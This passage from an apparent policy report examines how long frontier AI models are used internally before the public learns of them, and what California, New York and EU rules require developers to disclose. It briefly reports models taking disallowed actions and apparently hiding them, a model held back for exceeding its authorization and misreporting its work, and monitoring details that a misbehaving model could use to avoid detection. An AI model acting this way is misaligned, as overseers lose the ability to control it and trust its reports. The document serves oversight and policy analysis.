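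OpenAI used similar language about Astra in August 2026. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it said it could not "rule out" the Critical level. Within four weeks, it had written that Astra "may meet" the threshold, and then that it believed Astra did.

OpenAI's framework has no "cannot rule out" level. But if a model looks likely to cross a threshold, the company must start work on safeguards before it has formally decided whether the model does. If OpenAI forecasts that a model will reach Critical, it must add safeguards during development. OpenAI stopped any internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet the company's new security requirements, and began to monitor every use of Astra as an agent, including in training. Constantin reported that this monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead.

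The formal levels carry different duties:

| Designation | What the company must do |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, High in biology or cybersecurity | Secure the model during development and have safeguards against misuse before release. For cybersecurity, it also needs safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use |
| OpenAI, Critical | Have safeguards during development, even if it plans no release, and halt development until it has specified what those safeguards should be |
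| Anthropic, treated as CB-1 | Protect against chemical and biological misuse |
| Anthropic, below CB-2 | Nothing beyond the CB-1 protections |

The Critical duties were untested before Astra. OpenAI had expected to update its framework before any model reached the Critical level, but it was still rewriting the framework in August, when Astra was already close. The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had complained that OpenAI hadn't worked out how it would respond to Critical capabilities and that the framework wasn't much of a commitment. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development while it strengthened the safeguards, then decided they were good enough for release. Outsiders could see that the designation had consequences, but they couldn't have worked out from the framework which safeguards would be good enough.

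Anthropic calls its threshold for known chemical and biological weapons CB-1 and its threshold for novel ones CB-2. It treats Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2, and it gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 the same protections on the same basis. CB-1 is roughly comparable to OpenAI's High level for biology, which covers help that lets novices make known weapons. CB-2 is roughly comparable to OpenAI's Critical level, which includes enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new weapon.

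Anthropic treats a model as having crossed the lower threshold as a precaution, but gives its best judgement on the higher one, CB-2. In June, it judged in the system card *Claude Fable 5* that Claude Mythos 5 was below CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. If Anthropic had applied the standard that OpenAI later used for Astra, it might well have announced that it couldn't rule out CB-2. The public would then have heard, on the same evidence, that a model might have crossed the threshold.

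Whether a model counts as having crossed a threshold also depends on how the threshold is worded. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, CB-2 used to focus on help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing, but now requires a model that can stand in for world-leading specialists. Anthropic calls the change a clarification. But a model that gave a moderately resourced team a lot of help without being able to replace a world-leading specialist would seem to meet the old description and not the new one.

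Some outsiders doubt that these judgements will stay reliable. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's decision to release that model but thought the company's process for judging dangerous abilities was breaking down. He didn't think the process was on track to reliably get the right answer for Opus 5.

### Whether caution makes up for the uncertainty

Supporters of precautionary wording can reply that nobody has to recognise the exact moment if the warning comes early enough. OpenAI told the public about Astra the day after it concluded that it couldn't rule out the Critical level, while it was still testing the model. If it had waited until it believed Astra was Critical, the public would have found out over three weeks later. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a crossing must come as a surprise, at least for an ability that a company is already looking for.

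But the early warning depended on OpenAI choosing to run the tests and then to speak publicly. It acted because Astra had done unusually well on those tests. OpenAI's framework requires tests on some agents that it uses only internally, but it promises to publish results only for "major deployments", and the company can redact or summarise them. Any legal duty to test or report would apply regardless of the company's policy.

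Outside evaluators only partly solve this problem. METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its post about GPT-5.6 Sol. METR reports that the review didn't change its conclusions, but OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information.

Companies also have a reason to avoid a designation. Designating Astra meant that OpenAI had to delay it, pay for extra monitoring and accept that safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. A less cautious company could look at equally uncertain evidence and honestly decide that its model was probably below the threshold. If companies instead said "cannot rule out" about every new model, people might start to ignore the warnings.

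## How long models have been held back and how their dangers were announced

Between 2023 and the end of 2026, AI developers kept several of their best models from the public for two weeks to about ten months. In some cases the public knew for most of that time what the model could do, while in others it heard nothing until release day. The start dates are the hardest to establish, because companies nearly always announce when they release a model but rarely say when their staff began to use it.

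| Model | First internal use | First public word of its abilities | Limited release | Public release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Unknown. Pre-training ended around August 2022 | By March 2023, when OpenAI published results | February 2023, in a preview of Microsoft's Bing | March 2023 |
| o1 | Unknown. An early form existed by November 2023 | Press rumours in November 2023, results in September 2024 | Unknown | September 2024 |
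| Claude Mythos Preview | February 24, 2026 | March 2026 in *Fortune*, April 7 from Anthropic | Some weeks before April 7, 2026 | None. The related Claude Fable 5 came out on June 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Unknown, but before August 7, 2026 | August 7, 2026 | September 3, 2026 | September 2026, in stages, to paying customers |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Unknown | Late September 2026, about its faults | None known | None. GPT-6.2 Astra came out on November 17 |
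| Gemini 4 Argon | Unknown | September 30, 2026 | September 30, 2026 | October 13, 2026, to paying customers |

For the two oldest models, Buck and Anders, not OpenAI, supplied the starting dates, which are rough substitutes for first internal use. They put the end of GPT-4's pre-training about seven months before its release. OpenAI then spent six months testing the model and adjusting its behaviour, which is why people give the delay as either six or seven months. Some people used GPT-4 before its release without knowing it. On release day, Microsoft confirmed that the preview of its Bing chatbot had run on an early version for the previous five weeks.

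Buck and Anders count o1 as secret for ten months from November 2023, when a project called Q* already existed. The press wrote about Q* that month, so the secret was incomplete, but readers could not have learned from those reports how much better the eventual model would be at reasoning. An early research project is also different from a model that employees rely on, so o1's access gap may have been much shorter than ten months.

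### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic could tell during training that Claude Mythos Preview was likely to be unusually capable. It worried that the model might damage its own systems once employees gave it real work, so it ran the 24-hour stress test, its first of that kind. An early version of the model passed, and wide internal use began on February 24, 2026, according to Anthropic's April system card.

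In testing, the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic also saw its models take clearly disallowed actions on rare occasions and, even more rarely, apparently try to hide them. Late in its evaluations, the company discovered oversights that could have made it underestimate the model's abilities. METR had warned about problems like these in models that nobody outside the company can use. The public read about them only in April.

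The public first heard of Claude Mythos from the press. Singh and Dastin (2026), in *Anthropic Touts AI Cybersecurity Project With Big Tech Partners*, write that *Fortune* reported in March that Anthropic was testing the model, and that it had advanced capabilities and posed security risks. The report came between 5 and 35 days after staff began to use the model, depending on the day in March. Shares in cybersecurity firms such as Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike fell sharply after the report. Investors were reacting to a product they couldn't try, before Anthropic had published its test results.

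Anthropic made its own announcement on April 7, exactly six weeks after the internal launch on February 24. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) describes the delay as "at least six weeks", which seems right, because some employees must have used the model before the launch to review it.

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing with the announcement, to give the model to organisations that could use it to fix software before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security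 groups.

Many of the partners had been using the model for several weeks by April 7, so they got it fairly soon after Anthropic's own staff did. One partner was Google, which competes directly with Anthropic. The terms allowed only cybersecurity work, so Google couldn't use the model to speed up its own AI research. The case still complicates the argument that a company will keep its best model away from rivals. Anthropic gave Google access while withholding the model from ordinary customers, because Google maintains software that billions of people use.

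The public learned a lot about a model that it couldn't use. Anthropic published a system card of more than 240 pages, its first for a model it wasn't making generally available. The company also described some of the software flaws the model had found. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to the machine. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in a line of video-processing code that automated tools had tested five million times without detecting it.

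Outsiders could check these claims because the software's maintainers had already fixed the flaws. For many other flaws, which were still open to attack, Anthropic published cryptographic hashes. A hash is a short code computed from a document. It doesn't reveal the document's contents, but once the document is public, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the text hasn't changed. Anthropic could therefore avoid telling attackers where to look and still prove later that it had known about a flaw in April.

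Anthropic stated in a footnote to the system card that its decision to withhold the model did not come from its Responsible Scaling Policy. The main reason was the model's skill at cyberattacks. Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed the policy's formal thresholds for novel weapons or automated AI research, although it was less confident about automated research than it had been for any earlier model. It found the lower weapons threshold hard to judge and applied the matching safeguards anyway. A list of formally declared crossings would therefore omit the best-known case of a company withholding a model as too dangerous.

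### What the public got in Fable 5

*Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) reported on June 9 that Claude Fable 5 was the first widely available model from the Mythos tier. Anthropic's staff had begun to use Mythos Preview 105 days earlier. Customers have been able to use Fable 5 since its release, except for 19 days when a government order took it offline.

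The public hasn't been able to use all of Fable 5's abilities, because an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the cybersecurity questions people ask it. In the tests Anthropic published at release, the restricted version, Mythos 5, was far ahead of Opus 4.8 at tasks such as writing exploits and modestly ahead of Mythos Preview. Fable 5 scored about the same as Opus 4.8. The public therefore got a model in Mythos Preview's class for most purposes, but without the ability that had led Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview.

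Anthropic added another filter for work on frontier AI development, such as building the systems that pre-train large models or designing AI chips. It says Fable 5 could speed up other developers who have weaker safeguards. The filter also protects Anthropic's lead. Even after a public release, a gap can remain between what the public and the company can use a model to do, in the same skills that companies set thresholds for.

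The length of the delay depends on what counts as its end. *Beware delaying public deployment*, published by AI Futures Notes in late June, put it at four months and continuing. The paper doesn't count access for selected partners as public deployment, and suggests that such access probably misses most of the benefits. If the delay ended with Fable 5, it lasted 105 days. Ordinary customers still didn't have the cyber ability itself by the autumn. Since October 6, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three tiers of access to Anthropic's most capable models with fewer filters, and the Glasswing partners have moved into one of these tiers. Access is wider than it was in April, but Anthropic still decides who qualifies.

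### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI warned the public about Astra earlier in the process. On August 7, it announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, and wrote that the tests that worried it had taken place over "the past few days". The public therefore heard about the ability within days of OpenAI's staff seeing strong evidence for it.

OpenAI may have had particular reasons to announce quickly. In July, its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI said in the August announcement that Astra had not been involved. Having just had to explain that incident, OpenAI probably would not have wanted to explain why it had also kept quiet about a more dangerous model. It might have taken longer to make the announcement if it had been under less scrutiny.

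On September 1, OpenAI declared that Astra had reached Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the company still wouldn't say when it would release the model. The rollout began two days after this firm declaration and 27 days after the first public warning.

The exact length of the access gap is unknown, but it was probably more than 27 days, since employees were already working with Astra when OpenAI paused some of that work on August 7. The model was in training around the time of the July incident, since OpenAI included some of Astra's training in the two-week pause that followed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) devotes less than a page to internal deployment and nearly 30 pages to how well people can monitor the model's reasoning.

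As with Fable 5, ordinary customers did not get the ability that had caused the alarm. OpenAI first gave advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers and planned to extend them through Daybreak Blue, its programme for approved defenders. It trained the version for ordinary customers to refuse harmful requests. In the company's own tests, Astra refused 91.5% of the cyber requests that used tricks to get around its rules, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's other safeguards would have to stop the requests Astra did not refuse.

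OpenAI also slowed its work during these weeks by delaying a large training run for future versions of Astra until August 28. Anthropic is not known to have done the same with Mythos Preview in the spring. If a company keeps training at full speed while it delays a release, the gap between its models and those available to the public grows each week. Pausing training as well keeps that gap roughly constant.

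### Two models held back in the autumn

GPT-6.1 Astra is the least visible model in the table. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that, in late September, OpenAI said it had held the model back because it was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done. The public can learn from this explanation what was wrong with the model's behaviour, but not how capable the model was or whether it had reached any threshold that GPT-6 Astra had not.

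GPT-6.2 Astra replaced GPT-6.1 on November 17, nearly two months later. In the meantime, OpenAI had paused training of its most capable systems and resumed only after cutting off their internet access. The new model still had the earlier fault to some degree. OpenAI reported in the system card, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, that GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. People outside the company can compare those two models, but they can't try GPT-6.1 to see how much worse it was.

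Google's delay with Gemini 4 Argon was much shorter. On September 30, the company said it would withhold the model from the public for now, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). It first gave access to cybersecurity partners through a programme called Fairwind, which vets each organisation and limits access to approved teams. Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* noted that Google hadn't given a date for public release.

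The wait lasted 13 days. On October 13, Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced in *Gemini 4 Argon*, a post on Google's blog, that developers, businesses, scientists and consumers could now use the model. The page's title said it was available "for everyone", but Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users* noted that free users still couldn't get it. Argon meets the definition of a public release because any paying customer can use it.

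Google released Argon thirteen days after announcing it, but the access gap was probably longer. In October, Google claimed that Argon had helped its AI agents submit over 35% more code internally, with nearly a third fewer changes that engineers later reversed. Chrome's engineers had also used it to reorganise code across hundreds of files. Results like these take time to collect, so Google's staff had probably been using the model before September 30, though it is not known for how long.

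### The announced crossings

The table below lists the first model since 2025 that Anthropic or OpenAI formally declared had reached, or might have reached, each capability level. It also includes Anthropic's declaration in November 2026 that it had met its threshold for automated AI research.

| Date | Model | What the company announced | Timing relative to internal use | Timing relative to public release |
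|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | It could not rule out a need for the stricter ASL-3 safeguards against weapons misuse | After | Same day |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | High in biology, as a precaution | Probably after | Same day |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | High in cybersecurity, as a precaution | After | Same day |
| August and September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | First that it could not rule out Critical in cybersecurity, then that Astra was Critical | After internal work had begun | 27 days before, then 2 days before |
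| November 10, 2026 | No single model | Anthropic's threshold for AI R&D automation | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| November 17, 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | High in AI self-improvement | After | Same day |

For four of the five models, staff used the model before its release, and the public learned on release day both that it existed and that it had reached a dangerous level. The knowledge gap was therefore about as long as the access gap, as one would expect if companies treat the announcement as part of the release. OpenAI's framework encourages this for a High model, because safeguards against outside misuse have to be ready by the time customers get access, and the system card then has to explain them.

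Astra is the exception, and it was also the first model at a level where OpenAI's duties begin during development. This is a single case, but the change in duties may have affected when OpenAI spoke publicly, because the company had to interrupt its own staff's work, which would have been hard to keep quiet.

OpenAI had also given more general warnings before its first High models. In June 2025, about a month before ChatGPT agent came out, it described how it was preparing for models to reach High in biology. It did the same for cybersecurity in late 2025, saying in *Strengthening cyber resilience* that it was planning "as though each new model" could reach High. GPT-5.3-Codex followed in February. A reader of these posts would have known roughly what was coming and when, but not whether OpenAI was already using a model with the ability.

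No announcement about a particular model is known to have come before the model's internal use. If a model is dangerous mainly to people outside the company, and only once customers have it, an announcement on release day is early enough for those people to take precautions. It is too late for harms that can happen before release, such as theft of the weights or the model acting on its own inside the company's systems. Astra's warning came in time to prevent some of these harms, but only after the work had started.

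Companies sometimes announce an increase in danger without saying that a model has crossed a threshold. Mythos Preview is the main example. Another is the September system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, in which Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from models acting against their developers' intentions. The estimate went from "very low" to "low", which Anthropic attributed to greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. A count of formal crossings would omit this change, although it is more informative about what might go wrong inside a company than most entries in the table.

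### From months to capability

A delay of a given length hides more when progress is fast. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index gives a rough way to estimate how much. According to Epoch, the best model's score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards. If a company's internal models improve steadily and the public gets each one after the same delay, then

points hidden = points gained per year × months of delay ÷ 12.

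At the earlier rate of 8 points a year, GPT-4's seven-month delay hid about 5 points of progress from the public (8 × 7 ÷ 12). At the later rate of 15 points a year, a four-month delay hides the same amount (15 × 4 ÷ 12). If progress doubled again to 30 points a year, which is roughly what Anthropic means by a dramatic acceleration, a four-month delay would hide 10 points. To keep the hidden progress to 5 points, the company would have to release each model within two months.

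These figures are illustrative. The index has no natural unit, but 5 points is easier to picture by comparison with the gap between the best closed and open-weight models, which averaged about four months in early 2026. A company that held its models back for four months would have about the same lead over the public.

The same calculation gives small gaps for most of the delays in 2026. The gap was about 1.7 points for the six weeks before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, about 4.3 for the 105 days before Fable 5, and half a point for Google's 13 days with Argon. On this measure, the public was no further behind in 2026 than with GPT-4, even though models were improving nearly twice as fast.

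But a steady rate describes Mythos Preview poorly. Anthropic reported that it was a larger jump than most earlier releases, with gains above the company's previous trend. Such a jump opens the gap on the first day of internal use, when a calculation based on elapsed time would show almost no gap. The error is likely to be largest for the models that matter most here, because a model that improves suddenly is more likely to cross a threshold unexpectedly.

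A general index also hides how much the gap varies by skill. After Fable 5 came out, publicly available models were at most slightly behind Mythos 5 in ordinary programming but a whole model generation behind in writing exploits.

The formula also assumes that the company keeps improving its models during the delay. OpenAI paused training in August and again in the autumn, so its delays in those months probably hid less progress than they would have if training had continued.

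### Crossings that nobody disclosed

These tables include only models that somebody made public, so a threshold crossing that a company kept secret would not appear. Suppose that developers have crossed ten thresholds since 2025 and disclosed six. A list of known crossings would contain those six, and it would look the same if there had been only six crossings. The tables therefore can't show what share of crossings companies disclose.

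The problem is worse for recent models. If a company began using a model in March 2026 and kept it secret for as long as OpenAI kept o1, the public would hear of it in January 2027. A table that ends in December 2026 can't include that model, but it can include every long delay from 2023 that has since come to light. Delays seem to have shortened from seven and ten months to weeks, but that may be partly because the table is missing recent long ones. Increased competition gives Buck and Anders a good independent reason to think the trend is real, though the dates alone wouldn't establish it.

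Kokotajlo guesses that a frontier capability exists for three to nine months before the public hears of it. GPT-4 fits this guess and o1 is close. Mythos Preview and Astra are counterexamples, since the public heard about Mythos Preview well within three months and about Astra's cyber ability within days of the tests that revealed it. But the makers of these two models chose to talk about them, or their existence leaked. The guess is hard to test because the models that would support it are the most likely to be missing from the public record.

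The record is more useful for refuting claims about what always happens, since one counterexample is enough. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from ordinary customers despite a close race with OpenAI, so competition doesn't always force a company to sell its best model as soon as it can. Anthropic also described the dangerous model in detail while refusing to sell it, which shows that withholding a model and hiding it are separate decisions. Astra shows that a company can warn the public before release and lose only a few weeks.

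Mythos Preview also shows the minimum time that a dangerous model can go unseen by the public. For at least the five days between February 24 and the beginning of March, a company's staff widely used a model that could break into major operating systems, and the public had heard nothing about it. The public had no official account of the model for six weeks. A less open company, or one whose plans hadn't reached a reporter, could have kept the model secret for longer.

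The wording of an announcement can sometimes suggest that an earlier model crossed a threshold without the public being told. OpenAI called GPT-6.2 Astra its "first externally released model" to reach High in AI self-improvement. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model at that level helps roughly as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. The word "externally" leaves open whether an internal model reached High first. GPT-6.1 Astra would be an obvious candidate because it came between a released model that was below High and GPT-6.2, which reached it. There is no direct evidence that GPT-6.1 reached High, and OpenAI may have added the word only to be precise. But if GPT-6.1 did reach it, the public would have learned of the crossing up to two months late, through the announcement of a different model.

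By early December 2026, the public had learned of at least four recent models that were unreleased at the time: GPT-6.1 Astra and the three unnamed Anthropic models in METR's November study. Two years earlier, outsiders would probably have known about such models only from rumours. They now have official confirmation that the models exist and a little information about each, but they still cannot tell which thresholds, if any, the four have crossed.

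## What developers must disclose, and choose to disclose, about unreleased models

Most of what the public knows about unreleased models comes from companies that chose to talk about them. California, New York and the European Union have rules that address internal use, but the required reports go mainly to officials, and the public sees very little of them.

### What the rules require

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) puts its heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", companies that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year and have trained, or started to train, a frontier model. The law, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Whether the law applies doesn't depend on what the model can do.

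Every large developer has to publish a framework on its website. The framework must describe how the company sets its capability thresholds, protects unreleased weights, and reviews risks before deciding to release a model "or use it extensively internally". It describes procedures rather than particular models.

When a company deploys a model, it must publish a report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk. Deploying means making the model available to a third party, unless that party's main purpose is to help develop or evaluate it. A limited release to partners therefore requires a report if they use the model for their own work. Sending the model to METR for testing or using it internally does not require one.

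The company must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The summaries are due every three months, or on another "reasonable schedule" that the company chooses and reports in writing. The law doesn't specify what a summary must contain, so a company apparently doesn't have to name the model or give its test scores. The summaries are exempt from public records requests, and only officials who need the information may see them.

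This secrecy was a late change to the bill. A California Legislature analysis lists an amendment that took risk assessments of internally used models out of the public disclosure requirements and made the summaries confidential. Another amendment cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act's text, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), copies most of California's definitions and duties. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will receive the summaries, and a company can depart from the three-month schedule only if the office agrees. The office may pass the summaries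 on to other government bodies. California's law expressly lets officials forward incident reports and employees' reports, but it has no such provision for the summaries.

Large developers must also register in New York before they develop or operate a frontier model there. The office will publish a list of registered companies, but the companies don't have to list their models. The office can write further rules on reporting and publication, so New York could tell the public more without passing another law.

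The EU's AI Act is binding, and the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with it. According to the law firm BCLP, a company that signs the Code must send the European AI Office a Model Report before placing a model on the market. Charnock and colleagues write that the report must describe how the company has used the model, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. Officials in Brussels may therefore learn more about a model's internal use than officials in California do, but only when the company is ready to sell it in Europe.

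| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act and Code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | The same | Placing the model on the EU market |
| Content | A summary of the assessment | The same | A detailed report on risks, safeguards and use |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | European AI Office |
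| Deadline | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company sets | Every three months, or on another schedule the office accepts | Before the model reaches the market |
| Serious incidents | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| What the public sees | The framework, a report on each deployed model, and yearly anonymised information about incidents | The same, plus a list of registered companies | Summaries of the framework and Model Reports, where needed to assess or reduce risk |

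The AI Act may cover more than the table shows. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, note that the Act covers AI systems that a company puts into service for its own use. Under one of the Act's explanatory recitals, a model counts as being on the market if its developer builds it into such a system. An internal model with access to tools and company servers would usually be part of a system, so the duties could apply to it.

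But the same recital exempts models used for purely internal processes that don't affect people's rights and aren't essential to providing a product or service to others. A company could argue that automated research is such a process, though a regulator could answer that the research produces the company's next product. Kwon and Casper accept that the boundaries are untested. Elsewhere in the paper they assume the narrower reading, under which the AI Office would receive only a general framework and reports of any serious incidents for a model that stays inside the company.

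### One unreleased model under all three sets of rules

Suppose a company has $3 billion in revenue and offices in San Francisco and New York. It trains a model called Plover with 4 × 10²⁶ operations and assesses its risks in January 2027. Staff in both offices use Plover for AI research from February 1 until the company retires it on June 30. No outsider ever uses it, and no reportable incident occurs. The company has signed the EU Code and sends its state summaries at the end of each quarter.

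| Date | Who learns something | What they learn |
|---|---|---|
| Before February 1, 2027 | Everyone | The company's general thresholds and procedures, and that it has registered in New York |
| March 31, 2027 | The two state offices | A summary of the risk from internal use, which need not name Plover |
| June 30, 2027 | The two state offices | A summary of any further assessment |
| January 1, 2028 | The public | Both states' annual reports, which have no incident involving Plover to include |

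The two state offices would learn of the risk 58 days after staff began using the model, and the public might never learn of it. New York's office can include anything it considers relevant to safety in its annual report, so it could mention a trend towards dangerous internal models, but it has no duty to.

The European AI Office would probably learn nothing about Plover. The AI Act does require a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model will exceed 10²⁵ operations, a lower limit than the American one. It isn't clear that this rule binds a company that will never put the model on the European market.

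Small changes to the case would greatly change what the company had to disclose and when, even though Plover would be equally dangerous. If the company had told California that it would report every January 31 and July 31, the state would have received its first summary of these five months a month after Plover was gone. New York's office could refuse such a schedule. If the company had instead given forty partners access in April for their own work, it would have had to publish a report by the day they got access.

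If Plover had crossed the company's highest threshold, a summary would presumably mention it, but neither state law would require the company to tell the public. Both laws do require large developers to follow their own frameworks, so if this company's framework promised to announce crossings, breaking that promise would be a violation. The company could remove the promise for future models, as long as it published the change and a justification within 30 days. Both laws also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so while the company could say nothing about Plover, it couldn't claim that all its models were harmless.

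### What officials can't learn from the reports

Kwon and Casper find three gaps in the rules. One is uncertainty about what the rules cover. Both state laws refer to using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word. It could refer to how many staff use the model, how long they use it or how much the company relies on its work. A federal bill from 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, has a similar weakness. It would require developers to hand over code, training data and weights on request. But it bans only deployment by developers that don't comply, and it defines deployment as release outside the company, so a company that never released its model would risk little by refusing.

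Another gap comes from assessing a model only at fixed times. Companies have to keep a public model fairly stable because customers build products on it, but they can change an internal one every day. Kwon and Casper give the example of a company that assesses a model in January, then spends February training it further, giving it new tools and connecting it to other systems. By March the model may be much more capable, although no single change seemed important enough to report. The EU Code requires an updated report when a model's capabilities change materially, for example because it has more tools or more computing power to run on, but the developer decides which changes are material.

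Regulators still can't ask about a model they don't know exists. They often can't use their powers without facts that they could get only by using those powers. New York's register helps them find the companies but not the models. Neither state office has an independent way to check whether a summary is accurate. By comparison, American nuclear regulators keep inspectors at power plants, and drug companies must submit trial plans before testing on people.

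Internal deployment can generate outside signals, although Kwon and Casper write that it generates none. *Fortune*, for example, reported on Claude Mythos Preview within five weeks of its internal launch. But regulators can't rely on press leaks, and leaks rarely contain test results.

One possible remedy is to base the duties on what a model does, covering it if the company relied on its work, if it could reach sensitive infrastructure or if it ran with reduced safeguards. Regulators would need the company's help to find out whether a model met any of these conditions. A threshold based on the total computing power used to run a model would be easier to check, but it might cover harmless models and miss dangerous ones.

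The penalties are also small for large developers. New York can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. At its third-quarter revenue, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. Kwon and Casper suggest fines that rise with revenue, or a ban on releasing new models until a company has shown that its internal use complies. Either would matter more to a large company, but regulators would still have to discover the violation.

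### Whether a stock listing adds a duty

Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public brings it under securities law, which has no specific rule about unreleased AI models. A company that offers shares in the United States must describe the main risks to its business. It can be liable if its prospectus misstates something important to investors or omits a fact they need to avoid being misled. Once listed, it must file quarterly and annual reports and announce certain events within days, including a cyberattack it judges important to investors.

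Anthropic told the public in a November prospectus amendment that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. It isn't clear that securities law required this disclosure.

But a dangerous capability doesn't always matter to investors. An unreleased model that could help someone make a weapon earns no money, and a company might reasonably decide that the model's existence wouldn't affect the share price. Google's parent company and Meta have been listed for years, and neither routinely describes in its filings what its unreleased models can do. The listing therefore seems to add an indirect duty at most. Anthropic can keep quiet about a particular model, but it can't describe its research in a way that the model's existence would make misleading.

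### What fuller reports would contain

The state laws let companies decide what goes into a summary. Charnock and colleagues propose four categories of questions that companies could answer, and consider the burden each would place on them.

| Category | Examples of what to disclose | Main cost to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Benchmark scores, how internal models differ from public ones, and the share of internal computing they use | Rivals learn about a new model or research strategy early |
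| Usage | The tasks, how long models work without human direction, and how much of their work people review | Rivals learn how the company works, and the public may be alarmed |
| Safety mitigations | How the company monitors its models and how it has tested the monitoring | Attackers, or a misbehaving model, could learn how to avoid detection |
| Governance | Forbidden uses, who has access, and how staff report problems | The company may look careless |

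To address most of these drawbacks, they propose that companies publish a short summary and give the details to regulators or trusted evaluators in confidence. A company could tell auditors at once which family a new model belongs to, and tell the public after a short delay. It could report its use of computing power as a rough proportion instead of in chip-hours. This would help protect trade secrets, and it could also reduce competitive pressure, because a company that saw a rival moving most of its chips to internal research might feel it had to do the same.

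Charnock and colleagues distinguish the methods that shape a model's behaviour from the safeguards meant to catch bad behaviour. A company can usually describe its training methods without helping attackers, but details of its monitoring are more sensitive. Sharing those details with trusted outsiders can still be worthwhile. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new weaknesses, which the company could then fix.

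Embarrassment is harder to deal with, because a company that has to publish what it discovers about its own practices may look less closely. It may also point to a rival with worse practices and conclude that its own are good enough. Confidential reports reduce public embarrassment, but the company could still look bad to a regulator. Charnock and colleagues think the company benefits anyway from finding a problem before it causes an accident.

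If companies won't answer every question, four take priority: which behaviours worry them and how they would respond, how their internal models' abilities differ from those of their public models, what safeguards they have, and what share of the changes to their training systems a human expert reviews. The question about abilities is the most useful to the public because it directly concerns the capability gap. Even a rough answer, such as "our internal models are much better at cyberattacks than anything we sell", would give people information that no current law requires companies to publish.

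Charnock and colleagues want companies to report every 90 days, or sooner if their internal use changes significantly. They prefer this to adding a section to each system card, because a card comes out with a model and can miss internal work that never leads to a release. System cards could miss a model like GPT-6.1 Astra for this reason.

They acknowledge that outsiders would struggle to check the reports, but think companies have only weak incentives to mislead, since a false claim would stay on record. This seems optimistic, because a record discourages false claims only if someone later finds out the truth, which may not happen for a model that never leaves the company.

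Maheshwari and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, wrote a guide to producing one report that would satisfy California, New York and the EU. They propose that whenever a company starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, it should report why it believes this is safe. The company would still decide what counts as "substantially" more capable. The report can generally focus on the most capable or riskiest internal model, and signs that an employee might misuse it would go mainly to regulators. The report would have been due around February 24 for Mythos Preview, six weeks before Anthropic's announcement, and around February 1 for Plover, two months before the first state summary.

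### Results with and without safeguards

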